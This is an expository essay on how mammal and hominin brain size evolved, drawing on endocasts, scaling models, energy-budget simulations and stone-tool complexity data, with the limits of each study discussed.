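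An endocast doesn't show how many neurons a brain had or how they were connected. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, which examined 172 living and fossil specimens, warns that changes in the organisation of the cortex rarely if ever show on the surface. Claims about a fossil animal's behaviour therefore depend on comparisons with living animals. *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) ‘Archaic’ Mammal Onychodectes* describes a mammal whose neocortex covered only a small area on top of the brain, and infers that its learning and memory would seem simple compared with those of modern placental mammals. This inference is reasonable if a given area of neocortex did about as much then as it does now, which the fossil can't show.

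### Measuring a brain against its body

In the encephalization quotient, expected brain weight scales with body weight to the power of about two-thirds, so if a lineage's body weight increases tenfold, its expected brain weight increases 4.6-fold. If its actual brain weight only triples, its relative brain size falls by about a third, even though the animals have far more brain tissue than their ancestors.

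Researchers have to estimate a fossil animal's body weight, usually from the size of particular bones. An estimate that is a third too low makes relative brain size look about 31% too high. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, argue that earlier studies of whales produced a false pattern because they estimated body size differently for older and younger fossils.

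The formula may also have the wrong shape. On a graph of the logarithms of brain and body weight, it gives a straight line. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that a curve fits 1,504 mammal species better:

$$\log y = a + b\log x - 0.019(\log x)^2$$

Here y is brain weight and x is body weight. The last term bends the line downwards, so brain weight rises about 44% less steeply with body weight in the largest mammals than in the smallest. If the exponent were 0.7 for the smallest mammals, a tenfold heavier body would go with a fivefold heavier brain among them, but with a brain only 2.5 times as heavy among the largest. A straight line overestimates brain weight in very large mammals, which makes their brains look smaller for their body size than they are.

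Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, had analysed 1,311 living and 107 extinct species and reached a different conclusion. They fitted 30 straight lines to different groups of relatives, with exponents ranging from 0.23 in great apes and seals to 1.10 in hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). Venditti and colleagues think most such differences arise from fitting straight lines to a curve. But Venditti's test gave each order of mammals a single line, while Smaers and colleagues divided some orders, such as primates, into several groups. Some of the differences within orders could therefore be real, although the hominin line is based on only 11 species and the great ape line on seven.

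### Driven and passive trends

In the nineteenth century, the palaeontologists Édouard Lartet and Othniel Marsh proposed that mammals' brains have tended to grow over geological time. The largest brains have become larger, but that could happen even if selection did not favour larger brains in most lineages.

Suppose eight lineages start with 1-gram brains, the smallest that work. In each period, half the lineages with a given brain size gain a gram and half lose one, except that at 1 gram, the half that would have shrunk stay the same. After three periods, three lineages have 1-gram brains, three have 2-gram brains, one has 3 grams and one has 4. The average has doubled and the maximum has quadrupled, although gains and losses were equally common wherever both were possible. Biologists call this a passive trend. It occurs because lineages that start at a lower limit can spread only upward.

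In a driven trend, brain size increases in most lineages. If half the lineages gain a gram in each period and the rest gain half a gram, the largest brain again reaches 4 grams, but the smallest also grows.

| Brain size after three periods | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive trend | 1 g | 2 g | 4 g |
| Driven trend | 2.5 g | 3.25 g | 4 g |

The smallest mammal brains have stayed small. The first mammals, more than 200 million years ago, were probably small-brained animals like shrews. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the brain of the living Etruscan pygmy shrew weighs under 0.1 grams and that of the sperm whale up to 9.2 kilograms. This spread mostly reflects the range of body sizes, although it resembles a passive trend. A driven trend would also leave some small brains if a few lineages did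 not follow it.

A better test is to count increases and decreases along many branches of the family tree. Venditti and colleagues used their curve to estimate how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch, then added up the rates along the path to each living species. If the species whose lineages changed most also have the largest relative brains, most of that change must have been increases.

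This was true of mammals as a whole, but only because of three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. The trend was strongest in primates, whose brains grew on over 80% of branches while their bodies grew on fewer than 65%. The other mammals showed no trend. Selection therefore seems to have driven brain growth in a few groups, and Lartet and Marsh's proposal does not hold for mammals in general.

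Venditti and colleagues calculated ancestors' brain sizes from those of their descendants rather than measuring them in fossils. If brains shrank and later grew again, that could be hard to detect this way, and something like it seems to have happened after the dinosaurs died out.

### Bodies grew before brains

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago ended the Cretaceous period and killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Placental mammals, which include nearly all living mammals, spread into the niches the dinosaurs had left. Until recently, palaeontologists had very few good skulls from the next ten million years, the Palaeocene. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) added scans of 17 Palaeocene mammals, including newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado, and 17 from the next epoch, the Eocene.

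Mammals' brains grew in the Palaeocene, but their bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below its level in the age of the dinosaurs. This happened separately in several groups. Smaers and colleagues had inferred increases around this time from data that, according to Bertrand and colleagues, included no Palaeocene fossils.

Relative brain size then rose in the Eocene and varied more between species. The increase was greatest in the first members of living orders, such as early horses, whales, bats and primates. Their neocortex covered more of the brain's surface. The lobules that help control eye movements took up a larger share of the brain, and the parts that process smell took up a smaller share. Older groups with smaller brains and a greater reliance on smell eventually died out.

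The curved relation between brain and body weight could explain part of the Palaeocene decline, because measuring relative brain size against a straight line makes it appear to fall whenever bodies grow much larger. Venditti and colleagues cite this study among those whose findings their curve might explain. The curve is less likely to explain the Eocene results, because the early members of living orders had larger relative brains than other mammals of their time but did not differ significantly from them in body weight.

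Bertrand and colleagues argue that mammals could succeed with large bodies alone while food and space were plentiful, and that larger brains became an advantage once competition increased. Relative to body size, meat-eaters and omnivores had brains similar in size to those of plant-eaters in the Palaeocene but larger in the Eocene, as expected if hunting had become harder. The skulls are not direct evidence of competition, though, so this explanation rests mainly on timing.

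The results also count against the idea that upheaval generally favours intelligence. Living mammals with relatively large brains tend to be better at solving problems, which should have been useful in a devastated world. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's view that large brains would probably have been a disadvantage just after the impact, because they use a lot of energy. But the study did not compare the species that survived the impact with those that died out, so it can't show whether brain size affected survival.

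Larger brains may have helped mammals survive a much later wave of extinctions. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compared 291 living species with 50 that disappeared in roughly the past hundred thousand years. The living species' endocasts were 83% larger than those of extinct species of similar size, but only 14% larger after a correction for shared ancestry, so most of the difference was between whole groups of related species. Extinctions like these can raise the average brain size of mammals without any lineage evolving a larger brain.

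### Lineages whose brains shrank

Brains have also shrunk more than bodies in some lineages. According to Smaers and colleagues, this happened at the origin of bats, marsupials, several groups of rodents, and the group that contains shrews, moles and hedgehogs, which together make up over 40% of the species in their sample. But Venditti and colleagues found a trend towards larger brains in rodents. Either rodents' brains shrank early and grew later, or at least one of the two methods gave a wrong result.

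Domestic pigs, sheep and dogs face fewer dangers than their wild relatives and have smaller brains for their size. *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal that lived on Majorca and Menorca without large predators, also had a small brain for its size. These cases suggest that selection can remove brain tissue when the tissue no longer provides enough benefit, as it may have removed the eyes of cavefish. The domestic animals are weaker evidence because people chose which ones bred, often the tamest or the heaviest.

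A small relative brain size does not always mean that an animal has lost mental ability. A polar bear weighs about as much as a California sea lion and has a brain twice as large. But Smaers and colleagues report that the sea lion's ratio of tissue linked to higher cognition to tissue used for basic bodily and sensory functions is 3.6 times the polar bear's. They attribute the low relative brain size of seals and sea lions mainly to selection on body size.

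Relative brain size can also rise while the brain shrinks. In one reconstruction, early toothed whales evolved smaller brains and smaller bodies, but their bodies shrank faster. Smaers and colleagues, who produced it, warn that this result depends on how one interprets the whale fossils. In elephants, both brain and body size increased greatly. Two species can therefore have equally high relative brain sizes for different reasons, which need not include selection for intelligence.

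### How many neurons did Tyrannosaurus have?

In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tried to infer intelligence from dinosaur endocasts. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* may have had more than 3 billion neurons, more than a baboon, and could have been clever enough to use tools and form cultures (The Columbian, 2024). Kai Caspar and colleagues replied in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024) that such estimates are a poor guide to what dinosaurs could do.

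Researchers first decide how much of the braincase the brain filled, then convert brain size into a number of neurons and compare that number with those of living animals.

Gardner and colleagues repeated the first two steps. They assumed the brain filled 31% of the cavity and that its neurons were packed as densely as in living reptiles. They used a simple equation to estimate 771 million neurons in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which includes the cortex in mammals. When they allowed for the dinosaur's place in the family tree, the estimate fell to 378 million, with a 95% interval from about 100 million to 1.3 billion.

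Raising the filled share to 42%, the highest figure for crocodilians, would add about 27% to the 771 million. Treating the dinosaur as a bird in the simple equation would give about six times as many neurons for the same brain, or more than 4 billion. *Tyrannosaurus* was more closely related to birds than to any living reptile, but its brain was larger than that of any bird in the data, so the higher estimate requires extrapolating well beyond the birds used to derive the equation.

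The third step would be uncertain even if the number of neurons were known. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, calculate that body size accounts for about 80% of the variation in telencephalic neuron numbers across mammals and 60% across birds. An animal as heavy as *Tyrannosaurus* should therefore have many neurons, whether or not it is intelligent. Male southern elephant seals, which are much heavier than females, have brains averaging 1,431 grams, compared with 899 grams in females.

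Caspar and colleagues were answering Jensen and colleagues, who had criticised their 2024 paper. Both teams agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too vague for us to tell how intelligent the animals were. They disagree about whether we should expect warm-blooded animals to have more capable brains.

### Warm blood and the search for food

Birds and mammals are endotherms, meaning they generate their own body heat. Living reptiles are ectotherms and get most of their heat from their surroundings. Osvath, Němec and colleagues (2024), in *Thought for food*, propose that this difference explains much of the evolution of large brains, an idea they call the endothermic brain hypothesis. Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, use it to explain how some animals came to imagine the future.

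An endotherm uses about 20 times as much energy as an ectotherm and eats roughly ten times as much food by weight as an active reptile of similar size. It also has at least 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same size, and many species have more than 75 times as many. Osvath and Johansson suggest that these neurons help the animal find food that provides more energy than the neurons use. This would explain why animals already so short of energy use more of it on neurons.

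An animal can search more or less at random, or it can use what it knows about its surroundings to decide where to look. Osvath and Johansson argue that birds and mammals combined an older ability to map places with a new ability to simulate what they might see and do there. An animal that remembers two distant feeding sites, and knows how weather or time of day affects each, could compare the trips before using energy on either. Warm bodies also let birds and mammals travel further and search on cold nights. Seeing further on land had already made planning ahead useful, but on this account cold-blooded animals travelled too little to gain much from it.

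All the neuron counts come from living species, as does the evidence for simulation, such as the place-cell sequences that represent routes a rat might take. Osvath and Johansson also cite the finding that relatively large brains tend to go with longer lives in endotherms but shorter lives in reptiles. This fits the idea that only endotherms gain more energy from a large brain than it uses, but it is only a correlation. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether any living reptiles have a simpler form of simulation. If some do, it may have evolved before warm blood.

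Palaeontologists can use fossils to test whether larger brains appeared along with warm bodies. They infer warm-bloodedness from bone structure and chemistry, eggshell chemistry, and traces of feathers or fur. Caspar and colleagues compared this evidence with endocasts (casts of the inside of the braincase) and found that most extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded had no marked increase in brain size. Plesiosaurs and ichthyosaurs (both marine reptiles) and most dinosaurs kept fairly ordinary reptilian brains. One group of predatory dinosaurs, the ceratosaurs, seems to have kept them for about 150 million years.

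Brains grew markedly in the lineages that led to birds and mammals, and probably in the flying pterosaurs. In the bird lineage, growth came in stages during the Jurassic and Cretaceous, long after the first signs of warm blood in its ancestors. In the mammal lineage, the first marked growth and good evidence of warm blood both date from the early Middle Triassic, around 245 million years ago, though warm blood may be older. Researchers still dispute the methods for detecting warm blood in fossils, and they can miss modest brain growth in animals whose brains only partly filled the braincase.

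If Caspar and colleagues are right about these groups, a greater need for food did not by itself lead to larger brains, though warm blood may still have made them possible. The Max Planck Society's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* describes a related explanation, the expensive brain hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an animal must be able to meet a larger brain's constant need for energy, which a high and stable body temperature could help it do. This explanation fits the fossils more easily, because an animal able to support a larger brain might still not benefit from having one.

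## Why hominin brains grew

All apes are warm-blooded, but only hominins evolved very large brains, so warm blood alone can't explain the difference.

### The record in skulls

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists the braincase volume of most known hominin species. In primates, a millilitre of braincase volume corresponds to about a gram of brain. Chimpanzees average 405 ml. *Sahelanthropus*, which may be the oldest known hominin, lived about 7 million years ago and had 360–370 ml. The australopiths, a varied group of African hominins, appeared about 4.2 million years ago, and most of their species averaged between 420 and 510 ml. Much larger brains evolved only in the past two million years.

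| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
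| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Two species with small brains lived surprisingly late. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives estimates of 465–610 ml for its brain. *Homo naledi, a new species of the genus Homo* gives its body weight as 40–56 kg, as much as some small-bodied people today. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, was about a metre tall and had a brain of about 430 ml. It made sophisticated tools and survived until about 50,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues think that these lineages probably never had large brains for their body size. If so, whatever enlarged the brains of other hominins did not affect every lineage.

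Our own species' brains have also shrunk, by 11% based on the two averages in the table. (The paper's figure is 12.7% because it divides the difference by the smaller average.) Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols, probably made possible by language, gave better results with less brain tissue. We can't confirm this from skulls, and 29 skulls are a small sample of Ice Age people.

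### Steady growth or jumps between species

Brains could have grown gradually within species, or each new species could have started with a larger brain that then stayed the same size. Suppose one species lived from 2 million to 1.5 million years ago, and another replaced it for the next half-million years. Brain size might have risen from 600 to 700 ml in the first species and from 700 to 800 ml in the second, or it might have stayed at 650 ml in the first and 750 ml in the second. A line fitted through all the skulls would rise in both cases.

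Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated these possibilities by splitting the date of each skull into two parts. One was the average date of its species, and the other was how far the skull's own date was from that average. They did the same for body mass. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log V_{ij}=a+b_1\bar t_j+b_2(t_{ij}-\bar t_j)+c_1\bar m_j+c_2(m_{ij}-\bar m_j)+u_j+e_{ij}$$

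Here V is the brain volume of individual i in species j, t is the individual's date and m is the logarithm of its body mass. A bar marks a species average, u accounts for shared ancestry and other differences between species, and e is what remains unexplained. The coefficient b₁ measures how brain volume for a given body mass differs between earlier and later species, and b₂ measures how brain volume changed during a species' existence.

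In this analysis, brains clearly grew within species over time, but a species' average date had no significant effect on brain size. Later species had larger brains, but in the model, body mass and ancestry account for those differences. On this account, brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and new species kept the gains because their brains and bodies increased together. If brains had grown mainly when new species formed, the number of times a lineage had split should have predicted its relative brain size, but it did not.

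Brains also grew faster within later species than within earlier ones, and fastest within Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* had already found that hominin brain size relative to body size increased at an accelerating rate.

The ages and species of many of the 285 fossils are uncertain, so Püschel and colleagues ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, with 1,000 possible family trees. Their conclusions held when they merged similar species or changed how they estimated brain and body sizes. Body mass is the weakest part of the data, because 184 of the fossils had no estimate of their own. The researchers gave each of these a random value from the range for its species, matching period and region where they had enough fossils. If a species' body size increased over time, the random values could hide some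 of that increase and make the brain seem to grow more relative to the body than it did.

A year earlier, Tattersall and colleagues had argued instead that most increases in brain size came with new species, and that African skulls show no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. In Java, average volume rose from 917 ml in the oldest group of *Homo erectus* skulls to 986 and then 1,148 ml in later groups, but they suspect that the last group was a separate species. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how researchers classify fossils, because grouping several species under one name makes jumps between them look like gradual growth, and splitting one species into several does the reverse. Tattersall and colleagues believe that the fossil record contains more species than researchers have recognised. Püschel and colleagues merged species in some of their checks,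 but merging can't test whether some species have gone unrecognised.

If individuals with larger brains left more descendants, for whatever reason, we would expect brain size to grow steadily within species. If it increased mainly between species, more of the trend could be due to larger-brained species outcompeting and replacing smaller-brained ones. Tattersall and colleagues favour this explanation. They also find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages, in eastern Asia, Europe and Africa, so conditions in any one region are unlikely to be a sufficient explanation.

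### The proposed pressures

In 1998 the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed that a changing climate had favoured flexible hominins. A population suited only to wet woodland does badly when the land dries out and grassland replaces the trees. If the climate repeatedly shifts back and forth, the lineages that survive should be those that can live in either habitat. The hypothesis predicts that brains grew most where and when the climate varied most.

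The evidence for Potts's explanation is modest. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* reports that skull capacity is associated with both variable and harsh climates, but much more strongly with population density. The association with climate could also arise because hominins evolved large brains for another reason and could then live in more changeable places. Püschel and colleagues did not include climate in their analysis, although they suggest it as a next step. Stephens's argument about when learning is useful raises another difficulty, because inherited responses may be able to keep up with a climate that takes thousands of years to change. Potts's explanation works best if the climate changed too fast for inherited responses to keep up.

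Another proposal is that larger brains helped hominins get food that was hard to find, catch or process. If so, brains should have grown as hominins came to depend on such food. Comparisons of living species give this some support. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that brain size was consistently linked to diet in primates and to home range size in carnivores. They also found some evidence of a link with social life in primates. But *Collective action and the collaborative brain* calls the support for ecological explanations of human brains relatively weak, because neocortex size does not seem to correlate with several measures of diet and habitat.

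Social explanations, including the social brain hypothesis, do not require a change in food or climate. If people gain by outwitting each other, each person's improvement makes this harder for the others, and brains can keep growing in an arms race. The same could happen between groups, whose members also have to cooperate. The association between brain size and population density fits these ideas, though large brains may have helped people live at higher densities. The recent decline in brain size is harder for these ideas to explain. *Shrunken Social Brains?* points out that brains shrank around the world in the Neolithic, by more than the decrease in body size would predict, while people were settling in ever larger groups.

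Teaching and social learning could also have made larger brains worthwhile, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis holds. Better learners would have more to pass on, which would further increase the benefit of a larger brain. Brain growth should therefore accelerate, as Püschel and colleagues found. But they note that similar feedback between brain size and social life, technology or language would also fit their result, so we can't tell the cause from the acceleration alone.

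In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, Dornhaus, a biologist who studies animal behaviour, argues that mate choice may be the most plausible explanation. Dornhaus doubts that the usual benefits of intelligence explain why humans have so much more of it than any other animal. In this view, our ancestors preferred clever mates, and the brain grew beyond what survival required, as the peacock's tail did. Human-like intelligence would then be as rare an accident as the tail. The hypothesis predicts that cleverer individuals had more or better mates, but skulls provide no evidence of this. Mate choice also often exaggerates a trait in only one sex, whereas women and men both have large brains, so either both sexes must have been choosy or the genes involved must have had similar effects in both. Of the proposed explanations, mate choice has the least direct evidence.

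Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, argues that longer lives and slower maturation can explain both our brain size and our cooperative nature. Hawkes relies on research by Barbara Finlay and colleagues, who found that a mammal's brain size depends on how long it takes to develop. If hominins evolved to mature more slowly for some other reason, their brains could have grown without any selection for intelligence.

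### A model of the body's energy budget

Correlations can't easily separate these explanations, so Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a mathematical model of how females grow. They put in measured energy requirements and calculated which conditions would produce a human-sized brain.

The model divides the body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. It defines reproductive tissue as the ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg, and assumes that fertility is proportional to their mass. The energy available to a female at rest depends on her size and on how good she is at getting food. After she has maintained her existing tissues, she can use the rest for growth:

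$$R=K\,E\,m^{\beta},\qquad G=R-(313x_b+2697x_r+30x_s)$$

R is her energy budget, m is body mass, and K and β are constants estimated from measurements of growing people. E is her efficiency at getting energy, from 0 to 1, and G is the energy left for growth. The masses of the brain, follicles and other tissue are x_b, x_r and x_s. The number beside each mass is how many megajoules it takes to maintain a kilogram of that tissue for a year. These numbers come from *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024). By these figures, a 1.3-kilogram brain uses about 407 megajoules a year and 49 kilograms of other tissue use about 1,470, so the brain's share is 22%, close to the share measured in living people.

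At each age, genes determine how the female divides G between the three tissues. If she grows more brain this year, she has less energy for the rest of her body and for follicles. But the brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills. Better skills raise E, so she may have more energy for everything later.

The model measures skill in terabytes. In adults, half of the brain's energy maintains skills, and each terabyte requires 50 megajoules a year, so every kilogram of brain supports about 3.1 terabytes:

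$$\text{skill}=\frac{0.5\times 313\,x_b}{50}$$

In the model, a human-sized brain therefore has about 4 terabytes of skill. The proportionality between brain size and skill follows from the model's assumptions about how the brain uses energy, not from evidence in people or fossils.

Females use their skills to meet four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, as when foraging; facing nature with a partner of the same age; competing against another individual; and competing with a partner against another pair. The researchers varied the proportions of these challenges and looked for the combination that produced human brain and body sizes.

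González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, got the best fit with 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. These percentages describe how the simulated females divide their effort, not how much each challenge contributed to the growth in brain size. In the best-fitting model, ecological challenges made brains larger, while cooperation and competition between groups made them smaller.

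In this model, cooperation reduced brain size because females could rely on a partner's skills. Competition between individuals sometimes favoured larger brains, but it left less energy for the body, so the simulated females ended up smaller than real ones. When competition was frequent, skilled rivals could make food so hard to get that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females evolved to breed early instead. Challenges from nature, such as opening a nut, don't become harder in the model when foragers become more skilled.

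In González-Forero and Gardner's model, ecological challenges led to human-sized brains and bodies only when extra skill kept improving a young female's ability to get energy for a long time. If the benefit of learning levelled off quickly, a large brain did not help her get enough energy to be worth growing. The researchers suggest that accumulated culture may keep learning useful for longer, because there is always more to learn from others, but the model does not simulate teaching or the spread of knowledge.

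### What the match can show

In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) praises the method because it makes precise predictions that can fail. But he points out that the model can't assess the cultural explanation without including culture, and that some results depend on details such as how skill affects reproduction. Researchers have few measurements of how quickly people's skills improve with age. Because the model was built to explain human brains, its results provide little evidence about intelligence in other species.

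The model's match to adult humans is also weak evidence that real hominins spent 60% of their effort on ecological challenges. The researchers chose the proportions of challenges to match adult brain mass and adult body mass, and could also choose how quickly the benefits of learning levelled off. They chose several other settings by adjusting the model until it roughly reproduced human growth. The model's predictions about features it was not fitted to are a better test.

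González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared some of these predictions with fossils. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* takes about 250 steps. If each step takes 11,500 years, that is nearly 2.9 million years, which is close to the age of the genus *Homo*. The path also ends with a slight fall in brain size, but the fall is only about 20 grams and starts much too early. Other paths fit the fossils less well. Simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size far too soon, and the simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at the right size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles attribute these swings partly to the sudden change in conditions at the start of each simulation.

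The model also predicts that early hominins got most of their food by cooperating and that later ones relied more on their own efforts. Researchers have little direct evidence about how extinct hominins divided their time, but cooperative feeding in living chimpanzees is variable, which does not fit the prediction well.

### Brains that grow while selection acts on fertility

The 2018 version calculated only the endpoint of evolution. In the 2024 version, González-Forero followed the changes step by step. He started with females that had australopith-sized brains and bodies, then changed their conditions to those that had produced *Homo sapiens*. Adult brain mass rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, although nothing in the simulation selected directly for a larger brain or more skill.

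In the model, a clever female is no more likely to survive the year than a dull one, because everyone has the same chance of survival at every age. The number of young she has depends directly only on her follicles. Brain size at age a therefore evolves according to

$$\text{change in brain size}_a\;\propto\;\sum_j C_{aj}\,S_j$$

S_j is the strength of selection for more follicles at age j. C_aj measures how much genetic changes that increase brain size at age a also tend to increase the number of follicles at age j. If every C_aj is zero, brain size does not evolve, however useful a larger brain might be.

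At an early stage of the simulation, genetic changes that gave females larger brains at age 20 were associated with fewer follicles at age 6 but more at age 30. The energy budget would lead us to expect this if growing a brain delays reproduction but the skills it supports later provide more energy. Selection for more follicles in adulthood then makes larger brains evolve too. Hard ecological challenges and long-lasting benefits from learning matter because they create this link between brain size and adult follicle count during development.

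González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a "spandrel" in the model, the architectural term Gould and Richard Lewontin used for a trait that evolves as a by-product of selection for something else. Under this explanation, selection favoured higher fertility, and brain size increased because development linked the two. Brains did not grow because intelligence helped their owners avoid predators, survive droughts or live longer.

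The brain is still useful, because its skills bring in the energy that females use to grow and reproduce. It can therefore contribute to fertility indirectly. By the same definition, sharper teeth would be a by-product if their only benefit was that better-fed females grew more follicles, but many biologists would still say that selection had favoured the teeth. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles distinguish direct selection from total selection, which includes such indirect effects. Total selection on brain size is usually positive early in the simulation, but becomes slightly negative once brains reach human size, which means that slightly smaller brains would then be better. Smaller brains don't evolve because genes in the model control how tissues grow, and can't change brain size without affecting other traits.

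The model assumes no selection for survival, so its result isn't evidence that intelligence did not help real hominins survive. If McElreath's concern about sensitivity applies here too, allowing skilled females to live longer could change both the outcome and its explanation. The model also leaves out males and sexual reproduction, and assumes that the mix of challenges stays the same throughout life. Even under the human conditions, brains can shrink away instead of growing if the ancestral females have small bodies.

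Leadbeater and Thornton point out that researchers can't yet explain why fertility and brain size become so tightly linked. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite evidence that some genes are active in both the brain and reproductive organs, or affect both skull shape and fertility. Many genes have several roles, however, so this evidence shows only that some link is possible, not that hominins' brains grew through the energy trade-off in the model.

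An earlier analysis had concluded that direct selection on brain size must have made brains grow. It assumed that selection on traits other than brain and body size was unimportant and that the genetic links between traits stayed constant for millions of years. González-Forero makes neither assumption, but acknowledges that his simulation shows only how human brains could have evolved. Finlay and colleagues had also suggested that large human brains might be a by-product. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, most commentators dismissed that idea because such a complex, useful and demanding organ seemed unlikely to have evolved in this way. The simulation weakens that objection by showing that it could have, under certain assumptions.

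### Brain volume and ability

Brain size does not directly measure general intelligence or foresight. The model treats skill as a single quantity, so it does not distinguish one flexible ability from many separate tricks for getting food. It also does not include planning for future needs. Even if it correctly explained why brains grew, it would not explain how hominins came to solve unfamiliar problems or imagine the future.

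Brains of similar size can also be organised differently. *Homo naledi* had an australopith-sized brain, but Cofran and colleagues describe a part of its frontal lobe as more like ours than a chimpanzee's. In living people, this region is active during speech and stone toolmaking, but the resemblance does not show that *Homo naledi* could speak. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* argues that the species behaved in complex ways without a large brain. Its case rests partly on signs that *Homo naledi* deliberately placed its dead in deep caves, and other researchers dispute the claim that it buried them. Neanderthals had larger brains on average than people do now, but that difference alone does not show that they were better at reasoning or planning.

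## Stone tools and the long delay before technology expanded

Stone tools show some of what hominins did with their brains, which skulls can't, and they last long after wood, rope and skin have rotted. The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. By 2.6 million years ago hominins were making Oldowan tools, mainly sharp flakes knocked off a cobble with another stone. Handaxes, which are larger and worked on both faces, appeared about 1.7 million years ago. Hominins kept making them, with only modest changes, until between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. New kinds of tool then appeared much faster, but people took up farming only within the last 12,000 years, less than 0.4% of the time since the Lomekwi tools were made.

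Hominins made tools for millions of years before technology began to expand with no evident limit. Either they lacked some mental ability that this expansion requires, or they had it and something else delayed the expansion.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Archaeologists need a common measure of complexity to compare a chipped pebble with a spearhead. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (Perreault, Brantingham and colleagues, 2013) proposes counting procedural units, manufacturing steps that each contribute something distinct to the finished tool. Archaeologists can often work out these steps from the scars on a tool and the waste flakes left beside it.

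In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) applied this method to published descriptions of tools. They had explained their coding a year earlier in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. Their list has 33 possible steps, such as hitting the stone with a hard hammer, turning it to work on another side, and heating it so that it flakes more easily. Each step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it, so fifty blows with a hard hammer add one unit.

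They then estimated how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture. For this baseline they used tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked at random, and tools made by untrained people in experiments. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) reports one of these experiments, which found that untrained people could invent early flaking techniques for themselves.

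| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline: other primates, untrained people, random flaking | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Stone tools were significantly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that by then toolmakers relied on steps that earlier generations had worked out. The figures come from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and, for the oldest tools, from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. The magazine also describes a 19-step blade from Finland, so the two accounts disagree slightly about the maximum number of steps.

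The estimated date for reliance on cumulative culture depends heavily on the baseline. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier version of the research, put it at about 2 million years ago. That analysis compared tools with those of other primates and with random flaking, and also counted the kinds of tool at each site. Adding untrained people to the comparison sets a higher standard, perhaps too high, because they have modern brains and have used knives all their lives. A technique they can invent in an afternoon might still have been beyond an australopith working alone.

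The chimpanzee tools could also make the baseline too high. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of the Congo, fish for termites with brush-tipped sticks that take up to six steps to make. Few master the whole technique, which takes four to ten years to learn. Paige accepts that this may be a form of cumulative culture. If it is, some of the hominin tools within the baseline could also be products of cumulative culture.

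The sample also lacks sites from South America, West Africa and Asia east of the Near East, and most of its sites are from the past few thousand years. Rare steps are easier to find at sites with many tools, but Paige and Perreault had no data on how many tools each site contained. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures might have become complex earlier and left no trace. So cumulative culture probably began by 600,000 years ago, and may have begun earlier.

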